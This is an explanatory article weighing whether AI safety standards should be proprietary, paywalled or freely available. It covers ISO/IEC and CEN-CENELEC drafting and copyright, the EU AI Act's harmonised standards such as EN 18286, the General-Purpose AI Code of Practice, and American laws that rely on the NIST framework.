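# Should AI safety standards be proprietary, paywalled or freely available?

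## What a safety standard is, who owns it and how a law can rely on it

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of making, testing or managing something. A safety standard is one that aims to prevent harm. Toys, ladders and structural steel have long had safety standards. Committees are now writing them for artificial intelligence, covering topics such as how a developer should look for risks, test a system and keep people able to intervene.

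Most organisations that write standards are private. A standards body brings together experts, mostly from industry, and publishes what they can agree on. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work worldwide. The European Union recognises three European bodies: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. IEEE and ASTM are large American bodies. Many of these organisations fund their work partly by selling the standards.

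Lawmakers have begun to write AI laws in general terms and leave the technical detail to standards. Anyone who wants to know what such a law requires in practice may then have to buy a document from a private organisation. This has led to a dispute over whether AI safety standards should be kept private, sold, free to read, or free for anyone to copy and adapt.

### How a standards body writes a standard

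The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, one per country, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI). Those that sign up to work on a subject become "participating members" of its committee. The 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC directives, their shared rulebook, describes how a standard goes from idea to publication.

A project begins with a proposal, and the participating members normally have 12 weeks to vote on it. The proposal passes if two-thirds of those voting approve it and enough of them promise to provide experts. A committee with 17 or more participating members needs that promise from five countries, and a smaller one needs it from four. A no vote counts only if the country gives its reasons.

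The experts then form a working group and write a working draft. ISO says they act as individuals, not as delegates of their countries. Once they agree, the national bodies get a committee draft and have eight weeks by default to comment, and the committee must answer every comment. The committee circulates further drafts until the chair finds consensus, which the directives define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection comes from an important enough part of those interests to count. An objector can appeal but has no veto.

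The enquiry draft then goes to every national body for a 12-week vote. To pass, it needs two-thirds of the votes from participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Suppose 30 participating members and ten other countries vote. If 20 participating members vote in favour and ten against, the draft just meets the first threshold, but one vote against from any other country defeats it.

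The enquiry stage is also when the public can see the draft. National bodies circulate it as widely as they can in their own countries, and the comments they receive shape the national vote. The AI Standards Hub, a British information service, notes that ISO and BSI open drafts to public comment, while other bodies invite comments only from members or selected stakeholders.

If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise a final draft goes out for a six-week vote under the same two thresholds, and nobody may then change its technical content. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached this vote within 36 months, though a committee can ask for one extension of up to a year.

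These rules matter in Europe too, because the European bodies adopt many international standards. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell (2024) found that almost a third of CEN's publications came from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's came from IEC. They also report that anyone can apply to join a national body, but there is a membership fee, which the expert's employer usually pays, and that industry is the largest group of participants at ISO. A company with an expert on the committee can therefore read and influence the text years before outsiders can buy it.

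### Why the body owns what the experts wrote

Copyright normally belongs first to the person who writes the text, but standards bodies arrange to own it themselves. Under the ISO/IEC directives, the copyright in all drafts and published standards belongs to ISO, IEC or both, and contributors often hand over their material without any written agreement.

CEN is more formal, and its *Copyright* explains why. Belgian law governs the arrangement and treats a standard as a collaborative work whose rights belong to the contributors. CEN can enforce those rights only if the contributors transfer them, so each expert must sign an assignment of "exploitation rights", attached to the attendance list, to take part. CEN pays nothing for the assignment and does not name individual contributors in the published standard. It passes the rights on to its members, the national standards bodies, which sell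 the standard in their own countries.

Experts keep only their moral rights as authors and the right to use their own contributions inside their companies or in scientific papers. They may not sell that material in a way that competes with the standard. So an engineer who drafted half a standard without pay has no right to post the finished version online.

CEN says it holds copyright in its standards to fund the secretariats, meetings and translations that support the experts who write them. Unlike copyright in a novel, which rewards the author, this copyright funds the organisation that convened the experts. The case for selling standards therefore depends on whether that organisation could find the money some other way.

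### How a law can rely on a standard

A standard is voluntary when first published. Courts and lawmakers can then give it varying degrees of legal force, and four arrangements are common.

The lightest form of legal reliance needs no legislation. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what careful people do. If a child falls from a climbing frame and the parents sue the owner of the playground, they can point out that the rubber surface was thinner than a playground standard recommends. The owner may answer that the surface was safe anyway, and the court is free to agree.

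A statute can make compliance with a standard a legal defence, as Ohio has done for data breaches. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Chapter 1354*, a business may raise an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove, if it maintains and follows a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The defence has been available since November 2018 and applies to lawsuits alleging that a lack of reasonable security controls caused the breach, according to LexisNexis' *Ohio law provides legal safe harbor for compliant cybersecurity programs*. The Ohio State Bar Association's list of qualifying frameworks includes several from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes its documents for free, and the ISO/IEC 27000 family, which is for sale. An Ohio business can therefore earn the same protection with a free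 document or a paid one, so the price of the paid one matters much less.

European product law goes further, with the presumption of conformity. The legislature writes broad "essential requirements", and the European Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI for a harmonised standard to fill in the detail. If the Commission approves the standard, it publishes the reference in the EU's Official Journal. The authorities then treat a manufacturer that follows the standard as complying with the law it covers, as the Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. For example, a toy maker that follows the European toy safety standards gets this benefit.

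Legally, the toy maker could ignore the standards and prove the safety of its toys by other means. Gornet and Maxwell doubt that this freedom is worth much, because the other route takes more time and money and puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. A firm that wants to stay competitive therefore has little choice but to follow the standards. On that view, the presumption makes following them much closer to a legal duty than the word "voluntary" suggests.

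Incorporation by reference creates the duty outright. Legislators name an outside document in a law, without printing its text, and the document acquires the force of law. Judge Restrepo (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in the copyright case *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, described how this happened in Philadelphia. The city adopted the 2018 International Building Code, a model code from a private publisher, as its own building code. The model code includes ten ASTM standards on steel and aluminium in its requirements, so builders in the city have to meet them even though Philadelphia's ordinance does not mention them. Restrepo calls this "indirect" incorporation.

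A builder can therefore face penalties for breaking a rule whose words do not appear in the public code. The law also stays with the edition it adopted. ASTM has since updated nine of the ten standards, so a builder who buys only the current edition may not have the text that is legally binding in Philadelphia.

Standards also refer to one another. A normative reference is another document that a standard requires its users to follow, and that document may contain normative references of its own. Reading one rule in full can therefore require buying several documents.

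### Four sets of access terms

A standard is proprietary if a company or certification scheme owns it and either does not publish it or shares it only with clients, on terms the owner sets. Firms favour this when their methods are commercially valuable or when publication would help people cheat a test.

A paywalled standard is one that the owner publishes but lets people read only if they buy a copy or a subscription. ISO, IEC and the European bodies favour this model. CEN-CENELEC's *IPR and Patents* justifies it on the grounds that free standards are "not financially possible" and that the members depend on income from sales.

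A customer who buys a standard from ISO gets only a limited licence to use it. Under ISO's *Terms and conditions of sale*, the customer is a "licensee" and is bound by the terms as soon as they order or even open the document. Putting a copy on a company's internal network requires a further licence option, and copying parts of a standard into a book or software requires authorisation, as IEC and ISO's *Copyright* (2020) sets out. The restriction on copying is important for AI because developers may want to turn a standard's clauses into automated checks.

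Anyone can view a free-to-read standard online without paying, but the owner keeps the copyright and restricts copying. Standards bodies that run online reading rooms, such as ASTM, favour this as a way to meet demands for public access without giving up sales.

A standard is free to reuse if anyone may read, copy and adapt its text and build it into software without permission or payment. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that posts legal documents online, favours free copying of standards that have become law. Many open-source developers want free copying of technical standards generally.

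Letting people reuse a standard freely can matter more than letting them read it for free. A large AI company can easily afford a copy. A volunteer who maintains an open-source testing tool might be able to afford one too, but buying it would not give them permission to publish a tool that reproduces its clauses.

### Three things that "open" can mean

All four terms describe access to the text, and people often call a standard open or closed based on that alone. Two other things can be open or closed whether or not the text is.

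Copyright covers the wording of a standard but does not stop anyone from doing what the standard requires. A builder who has read an ASTM clause on bolt spacing can space bolts that way without ASTM's permission. A patent on the method would stop the builder from using it without the patent holder's permission, however the builder learned of it. A patent is called standard-essential when nobody can comply with a standard without using the patented method.

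Under the ISO/IEC directives, ISO and IEC own the copyright in a standard, while firms keep any patents they hold. Everyone involved in drafting must tell the committee about relevant patents they know of. The committee then needs a statement from each patent holder that it will negotiate licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Without that statement, the standard can be published only with special permission from the governing council. ISO and IEC take no part in the negotiations, so someone who buys the standard doesn't learn from it what a licence will cost.

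The other is being able to see material that is left out of the published text. This material consists of the questions, data or attack scenarios that a laboratory uses to check whether a system complies, and the record of drafting. The public can see and comment on one late draft, but not the earlier work. ISO forbids participants to share working documents, minutes or any content from drafts outside the committee, although they may share formal resolutions. CEN and CENELEC have a similar rule, and under their code of conduct participants must not reveal the identity or employer of anyone else at a meeting.

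Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. The complaint concerned JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that writes harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. The European Commission replied that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so the public interest that the EU's highest court had found in disclosing finished standards did not extend to them. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

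The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to the case page for the European Commission's reply (2026). Two days later, her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made public a request for more openness nonetheless. The complaint was about who shapes the rules, so access to the finished text cannot settle it, even though the Commission is right that a draft binds nobody.

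A standard can be open in some respects and closed in others. Suppose a hypothetical Agent Shutdown Standard sets requirements for stopping an AI agent that has begun to misbehave. The body that wrote it lets anyone download the text, translate it and build it into software. However, clause 7 requires a particular way of sending the stop signal, and a company holds a patent on that method. Anyone can reprint the clause, but a start-up that ships a product complying with it needs a licence. Testing laboratories check compliance with 400 scenarios that they keep secret so that developers cannot tune their agents to pass. The committee's minutes are also secret, so nobody outside can find out whether the company with the patent proposed clause 7.

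Now suppose the body charges 150 euros for the same text and forbids copying, but clause 7 uses a patent-free method and the scenarios and minutes are online. The student may never see the standard, but the start-up can buy one copy and build what the standard describes without further permission.

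## Which AI laws rely on standards, and which of those standards the public can read

The European Union's AI Act relies on standards more heavily than any American AI law. It entered into force in August 2024 and places its heaviest duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. *AI Act*, the European Commission's online overview of the law, lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers, and AI safety components in surgical robots.

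Providers must manage the risks of these systems, use suitable data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not define "appropriate" with numbers or test methods. For example, it requires a firm that sells CV-sorting software to look for bias in its data, but does not specify which measurements to make or how large a gap between groups is too large.

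Legislators left that kind of detail to harmonised standards. But in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote that standards probably could not fix accuracy thresholds for every system. They expected the standards to set rules for choosing a metric and threshold, and for documenting the evidence that the choice was sound. A firm would still have to pick its own number and justify it as the standard requires.

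### How the AI Act uses standards

Article 40 of the Act gives the presumption of conformity to providers that follow a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so following a standard on logging gives no presumption about data quality. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that the presumption moves the burden of proof to the public authorities, who must show that the system breaks the law.

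Several EU product laws also let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside assessor, if it has applied harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for the AI system. A manufacturer that uses its own technical solution instead can still sell the product, but it needs an outside assessor.

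The Act's fallback is common specifications, which are technical requirements the Commission writes itself. Article 41 allows them only if no suitable standard has been cited, the Commission expects none within a reasonable period, and the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline, departed from what it asked for or dealt poorly with fundamental rights. Following common specifications brings the same presumption as following a standard. A provider that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least as good. Once a harmonised standard covering the same ground is cited, the Commission must repeal the specifications.

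Common specifications, the AI Act's fallback for harmonised standards, are EU legislation, so the Official Journal would print them in full in every official language, and anyone could read and copy them. For a harmonised standard, the Official Journal prints only the title and number, and readers have to buy the text. The Act gives both the same legal effect but gives priority to harmonised standards.

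### What JTC 21 has finished

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and wanted them by April 2025. According to a timetable from the Council of the EU, the Commission issued a new request in 2025 with a deadline of August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were due to apply. Even if JTC 21 had met that deadline, companies would have had almost no time to read the standards and act on them.

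The requested standards cover ten areas:

- risk management
- data governance and quality
- logging
- transparency for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

According to the Joint Research Centre, the committee often struggled to agree even on which new documents to write and what each should cover. It also couldn't simply adopt what ISO and IEC had already published, because much of that work had different aims.

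By October 2025 the delay was serious enough for CEN and CENELEC to change their procedure. Under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then make final comments on each draft before the public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, the standard could be published without a formal vote.

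Skipping the formal vote puts outsiders at a disadvantage, because they can comment only at the enquiry stage and JTC 21 will not deal with those comments until the next version of the standard. A charity could therefore point out a serious gap in the draft, have its comment accepted and still see the gap in the first edition, which companies will use to prepare for the law. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary, and said the enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders.

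EN 18286, the first standard written for the Act, came out in July 2026. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, checks and records a company uses to make sure its AI systems comply. It seems to have taken the longer route, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an online shop's page for the document, lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication on 30 July and described the standard as a clearer way to show compliance with Article 17, the Act's quality-management duty.

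The standard has since gained legal effect. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates this to 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The Commission announced the standard's citation five days later, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

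EN 18286 covers how the provider runs its organisation but not how accurate, robust or secure a particular system must be, so a manufacturer that wants to avoid an outside assessor needs other standards too. One of these, the cybersecurity standard, went to public enquiry in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027, five months after the deadline in the second request.

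According to a fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. The first number overstates progress because it includes technical reports on topics such as environmentally sustainable AI, and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. Neither explains how a provider can meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

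Commission officials check each standard against the Act before it can be cited and so gain legal effect. Seven officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 when the European Commission replied to the Ombudsman, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. They advise on the law but do not write the text. If the European Parliament or a member state objects to a standard after it is cited, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. The Commission has also given CEN and CENELEC several grants towards writing the standards, which members of the public still have to buy.

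### What a reader can learn without buying EN 18286

The clauses of EN 18286 that set out what a company should do are paywalled. The title, the scope and a general description are free, and so is the Commission's decision citing the standard.

While the standard was still a draft, the Greek standards body posted CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) on its website for the public enquiry, although the committee's earlier drafts were confidential. The draft's contents list includes an annex on how the standard works alongside other harmonised standards, and others comparing it with ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, and with ISO/IEC 42001.

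The last annex, ZA, may matter most to someone outside the industry. It sets out how the standard relates to the AI Act's requirements. According to the European Commission, every standard cited for the Act is to have such an annex, matching legal requirements to clauses. The annex therefore shows how far the presumption of conformity extends, but it is part of the document that people have to buy.

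Suppose a company rejects a job applicant after its software ranks her CV near the bottom. She reads Article 17 of the EU AI Act online and finds that the software's provider must have procedures for managing data. The provider says it follows EN 18286. To judge whether that answers her complaint, she needs the standard's clause on data and the annex linking it to Article 17. The provider and the authority that supervises it have both, but she would have to buy the standard to read them.

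### Which dates now apply

The missing standards have already changed the law's timetable. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start date to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards. Under that approach, a slow private committee could have delayed legal protections for people affected by AI.

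Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Under the European Union's July 2026 regulation, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation's preamble cites delays to standards, common specifications and guidance, and the slow appointment of national authorities, as reasons for the postponement. Late standards from JTC 21 can no longer move the dates on their own, although legislators could postpone them again.

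The regulation also requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies, "without undue delay", for more standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the older product laws together. These should save a maker of medical devices, for example, from documenting and testing the same thing twice. They are to build on the existing harmonised standards, so a reader may need several documents to understand one set of duties.

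The regulation lets all small and medium-sized enterprises meet the quality-management duty in a simplified way, which previously only the smallest firms could do. A start-up may therefore need less of EN 18286 than a large provider does, but it has to know what the standard requires before it can decide which parts to leave out.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in December 2023, before the AI Act passed. It describes how an organisation should set AI policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and improve its practices. Companies can have an outside auditor certify that they follow it, and many expected it to serve for the Act as well.

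The European Commission decided against using ISO/IEC 42001 for the quality management system that the AI Act requires, saying that the standard's goals and definitions are not aligned with that system. The Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the final Act, according to Smith's newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

The Joint Research Centre had earlier explained that ISO and IEC's AI work as a whole tends to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, and concentrates on how organisations behave. The Act, by contrast, regulates products to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

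With CV-sorting software, for example, a company managing risks to its own objectives might worry about lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers. If the software unfairly rejects older applicants and nobody notices, the company may rate the risk as low. Under the Act, the harm to those applicants counts whether or not it affects the company. A company could therefore manage risks to its own objectives well and still not meet the Act's risk management requirements.

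Smith notes that "quality" in EN 18286 means compliance with the provider's obligations under the Act, which surprises people used to ordinary quality management. The draft included notes and an annex for companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001, so their earlier work is not wasted.

The decision did not help anyone who wanted a free text, since one paywalled document replaced another. A company that bought ISO/IEC 42001 in the hope of meeting the Act now has a second standard to buy. The Commission still had a good substantive reason to reject ISO/IEC 42001. A presumption of conformity makes sense only if the standard requires what the law requires, even though adopting an international standard may be cheaper than writing a new one.

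### The free code for general-purpose models

The AI Act treats general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from high-risk systems. The Commission's requests to CEN and CENELEC left out the duties on these models, so JTC 21 is not writing harmonised standards for them. Companies can instead use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is free online. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright and, for the most advanced models, safety and security.

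The code consists of commitments, each with more specific measures. Commitment 8 in the safety chapter, for example, covers who within a company is responsible for managing severe risks. Its first measure requires a developer to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. The developer must describe these assignments in its safety framework.

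The text of the EU GPAI Code of Practice is public, so outsiders can argue about it in detail. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the measures of Commitment 8, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist for companies. Anyone can check the report against the Code's wording and dispute it. A similar commentary on EN 18286 would be harder to check, because each reader would need to buy the standard.

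The code has a weaker legal role than a harmonised standard. A company can rely on it to show that it meets its duties, but following it brings no presumption of conformity. The European Union repeated this point in its July 2026 regulation, which also removed the Commission's power to give the code general legal validity through an implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether the code adequately covers the duties and publishes its conclusion. A developer that does not sign the code must show compliance in another way.

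Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties behind it are mandatory and have been enforceable since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Even without a presumption of conformity, companies have a practical reason to follow the code, because a regulator that has found it adequate will probably check first whether they have followed it.

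The code is also provisional, since Article 53 of the Act lets developers rely on a code of practice only until a harmonised standard is published. If the Commission requests such a standard for general-purpose models, and CEN and CENELEC sell it as they do their other standards, a paid standard with stronger legal effect will replace the free code.

The Commission has used the same approach for labelling AI-generated content. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* describes a voluntary code that helps companies meet the duty to label deepfakes and certain AI-written texts. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it can issue binding common rules.

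### American laws and the NIST framework

In the United States, lawmakers have usually relied on free documents, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, which the federal agency NIST published in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" means working out where a system will be used and whom it could affect, "measure" means testing and tracking the risks, and "manage" means deciding which risks to treat and how.

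NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use and added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. The framework is free to read, and because American copyright law does not protect works by federal employees, developers in the United States can also copy it into software or rewrite it for a particular industry.

Colorado was the first state to build a risk-management framework into a broad AI law. Its 2024 act required companies that used AI for important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, to run a risk-management programme. It had to be reasonable in light of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. As under Ohio's cybersecurity law, a business could choose between a free document (NIST's) and a paid one (ISO/IEC's).

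That provision never took effect. The legislature postponed the act to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them challenge the results. It drops the duty to run a risk-management programme, along with the reference to the frameworks.

Texas uses the NIST framework as part of a legal defence. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits certain intentional misuses of AI, such as building a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company can escape liability if it discovers a violation itself in one of several ways, including through an internal review, but the review counts only if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

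Following the profile is not enough for the defence, because the company must also find the problem. The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, whereas Philadelphia's building code still refers to old editions of the ASTM standards. When NIST revises the profile, the conditions of the defence therefore change without a vote in the Texas legislature. Companies and the public can at least read the new version on the day NIST releases it.

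California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since 1 January 2026, does not name a particular standard. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to write a safety framework, publish it on their websites and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

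Under SB 53 the public can read each developer's framework, which contains its own rules, with some gaps. A developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. A framework can also refer to a paywalled standard. If a developer writes that its risk process follows ISO/IEC 42001, readers without access to that standard can't tell what the developer has promised to do.

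New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. After amendments agreed with the governor, it closely follows California's SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework and explain how they take standards into account, but both laws let companies choose which standards to use. This avoids making a private text compulsory, but makes companies harder to compare because two developers can comply by following different documents.

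The federal government is relying on voluntary commitments. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

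Setting a deadline for writing those standards does not commit anyone to publishing them. If only the companies, their auditors and the government can read them, the public may hear that a company passed its audit without knowing what the auditor checked. Publication would let outsiders judge whether the minimum requirements are demanding, and let smaller developers that did not sign the accord adopt the same controls.

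The documents compare as follows.

| Document | Author | Access term | Legal role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EN 18286, quality management | CEN and CENELEC, through JTC 21 | Paywalled | Presumption of conformity with the AI Act's quality-management duty, as far as the standard covers it |
| Other harmonised standards for high-risk AI | CEN and CENELEC, through JTC 21 | Paywalled on publication, under the bodies' current model | Presumption of conformity once cited |
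| Common specifications | European Commission | Free to reuse | Presumption of conformity where suitable standards are missing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Paywalled | No presumption under the AI Act; an option in Colorado's replaced 2024 act |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts, for the European Commission | At least free to read | A way to show compliance, without a presumption |
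| AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI profile | NIST | Free to reuse | Profile forms part of a defence in Texas |
| Safety frameworks under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Each large developer | Free to read, with redactions | Developers must publish them; the RAISE Act applies from 2027 |
| Minimum standards for internal controls | Due under the White House accord | Not yet known | Part of a voluntary commitment |

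## The case for selling standards

The organisations that publish the paywalled documents in the table say they could not do their work without income from sales. They and their allies also argue that selling standards keeps the drafting independent and the text reliable. They add that neither Europe nor any government that adopts a standard has the right to give away what others own. Some of these arguments are stronger for AI than for steel or ladders, and some are weaker.

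### Readers pay, so taxpayers need not

Writing a standard costs money even when the experts are unpaid. *Why Aren't Standards Free*, from ANSI, the institute that coordinates American standards work, says the price covers staff who schedule meetings, circulate drafts, notify the public and run ballots. They also maintain catalogues and help customers find the right document. Part of the price of an international standard supports the central offices of ISO and IEC. Most of these costs remain when customers download a file instead of buying a printed book.

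Someone has to pay for developing standards. In *Statement of Keith Kupferschmid* (2026), the head of the Copyright Alliance, an American lobby group for copyright owners, told Congress that without income from copyright the work would probably fall to government agencies, which would need public money and new staff. John Belcik, whose International Code Council publishes the building code that Philadelphia adopted, said in a press release from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) that the present system "costs taxpayers nothing". On this view the system is also fairer, because lift manufacturers, who profit from a lift standard, can pay for it instead of taxpayers who never open it.

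But sales do not pay for the most valuable contribution, the experts' time. Orgalim's *From delay to delivery* (2025), a position paper from a European industry federation that defends the current system, says that industry already bears much of the cost of developing standards and asks for tax incentives for companies that take part. A company can lend an engineer to a committee for three years and then have to buy the resulting standard. Taxpayers also contribute through the Commission's grants to CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards.

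ANSI argues that sales are needed to support the volunteers who write standards. Fifty unpaid experts in 20 countries will not produce a standard unless somebody organises them, and that person needs a salary. This is a good argument, but it justifies recovering only the cost of organising the work. ANSI's list of the costs that sales cover also includes teaching legislators the value of voluntary standards and defending standards in court, so customers are paying for advocacy too.

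The people a safety standard protects are often not the people who read it. A job applicant benefits if CV-sorting software follows a good standard, whether or not she has heard of it. Defenders of sales can argue that she need not pay, because the software company buys the standard and recovers the cost from its customers. This argument doesn't cover an applicant who wants to check the standard herself, since she would have to buy it and couldn't pass the cost on.

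Since January 2025, Slovenia's national standards body has given harmonised standards free to anyone who asks, with funding from the economy ministry, according to the consultancy Mesopartner. Taxpayers now pay for the standards, as Kupferschmid would predict, but the government evidently thinks the access is worth the money.

A few large AI developers could easily pay for the whole process of writing safety standards, instead of readers or taxpayers. It would be fair to ask them, since their products create much of the need for the standards. The argument that selling standards spares taxpayers is therefore weak for AI, and the case for sales depends more on what those developers might get in return for their money.

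### Many small buyers are safer than a few large sponsors

James Thomas, then president of ASTM, conceded that an organisation could give its standards away: "It's a business model. It's a choice" (Thomas, 2016). But it would then have to rely on fees for membership, projects and meetings, and he argued that these would be so steep that many of ASTM's members could no longer afford to help write the standards. ASTM prefers to keep membership cheap and charge for the documents. In effect, Thomas puts cheap participation ahead of free access, because he thinks a broad committee is less likely to write a standard that shuts out competitors.

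The same reasoning applies to sponsors. Suppose three AI developers fund a standards body's AI work, and its committee drafts a clause giving outside testers access to each new model before release. One of the developers mentions that it is reviewing its sponsorship. The body's managers may then decide on their own to delay the project, without the developer having to win a vote. A body that sells standards to thousands of customers can ignore such a threat from any one of them. Few industries are as concentrated as frontier AI, so this argument is stronger for AI than for most products.

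However, companies can also influence a standard by employing the people who write it. Gornet and Maxwell found that industry is the largest group at ISO, which sells its standards. Sales don't always make participation cheap either, because the national bodies also charge membership fees. Orgalim says that if other organisations help write technical specifications for EU law, they should not have barriers such as membership fees. It also wants public money to help smaller companies take part, which suggests that income from sales has not made participation affordable for them.

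Defenders of sales can reply that sponsorship would give large developers a second kind of influence, in addition to the experts they send to committees. An expert from a large developer has to persuade a committee that includes its competitors, and the other members can outvote its allies. A sponsor can put pressure on the whole organisation, including over which projects it starts. This reply is convincing, but only against voluntary sponsorship. A legislature could instead impose a levy on large developers and pass the money to the standards body under a fixed formula, so that no developer could withdraw its share because it disliked a clause.

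A standards body funded by a levy would depend on the government that sets the levy. In *Statement of Jim Pauley*, Pauley (2026), speaking for the National Fire Protection Association, an American publisher of fire codes, stressed that the United States relies on "independent, nonprofit" organisations for its safety standards. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals might well prefer lenient standards. Sales income protects a standards body from that pressure too, and it is hard to design public funding that protects it equally well.

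### Copyright keeps one authoritative text

If a developer and its auditor work from copies that differ by one clause, the auditor may certify something the standard does not allow. Copyright lets the standard's owner stop people from circulating altered copies. Steele, an ISO official, said in Intellectual Property Watch's *International Standards Key To Helping The World With Many Issues, ISO Says* (2012) that copyright makes the ownership of a standard clear and lets ISO update it as technology changes. In a guide, CEN-CENELEC (2017) require their members to sell standards in a way that "secures the value and content" of the publications.

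Kupferschmid also warns that when people post outdated standards online, AI companies may collect them as training data, and their models may then give users wrong and possibly dangerous answers. The risk would be particularly high for AI safety standards, because methods of testing AI go out of date quickly. An engineer who asks a chatbot how to test an AI agent could get a procedure that a standards committee has dropped because it was too easy to cheat.

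Yet a paywall may make this problem worse. If old editions circulate freely while the current one is for sale, AI models will learn from the old ones. Publishing the current edition for free, clearly marked as current, would give them a better source. Removing old editions would also cause trouble, because some are still law, as in Philadelphia.

NIST's experience also counts against the argument. Anyone in the United States can copy and alter its AI Risk Management Framework, but readers who want the official version know to go to NIST, which has added to it without relying on copyright. A private standards body could use trademark law to reserve its name and numbering for the official text. Free access would make errors easier to catch, because anyone could compare a suspicious copy with the original.

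Copyright covers some copying that trademark law does not. Suppose a company copies most of an AI testing standard, leaves out the two most expensive tests and sells the rest as its own "agent safety checklist". A trademark claim would probably fail because the company has not used the standards body's name, but a copyright claim could succeed. This is a reason to let standards bodies control altered copies, but not to charge people for reading the official version.

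### Europe cannot give away what ISO and IEC own

The European bodies reuse international standards under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC. In Danish Standards' *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), CEN, CENELEC and their members described European standards as "largely identical to international standards". ISO and IEC still own the wording they contributed, so if EU law required free publication, CEN would have to give away text it doesn't own. ISO and IEC have taken this issue to court.

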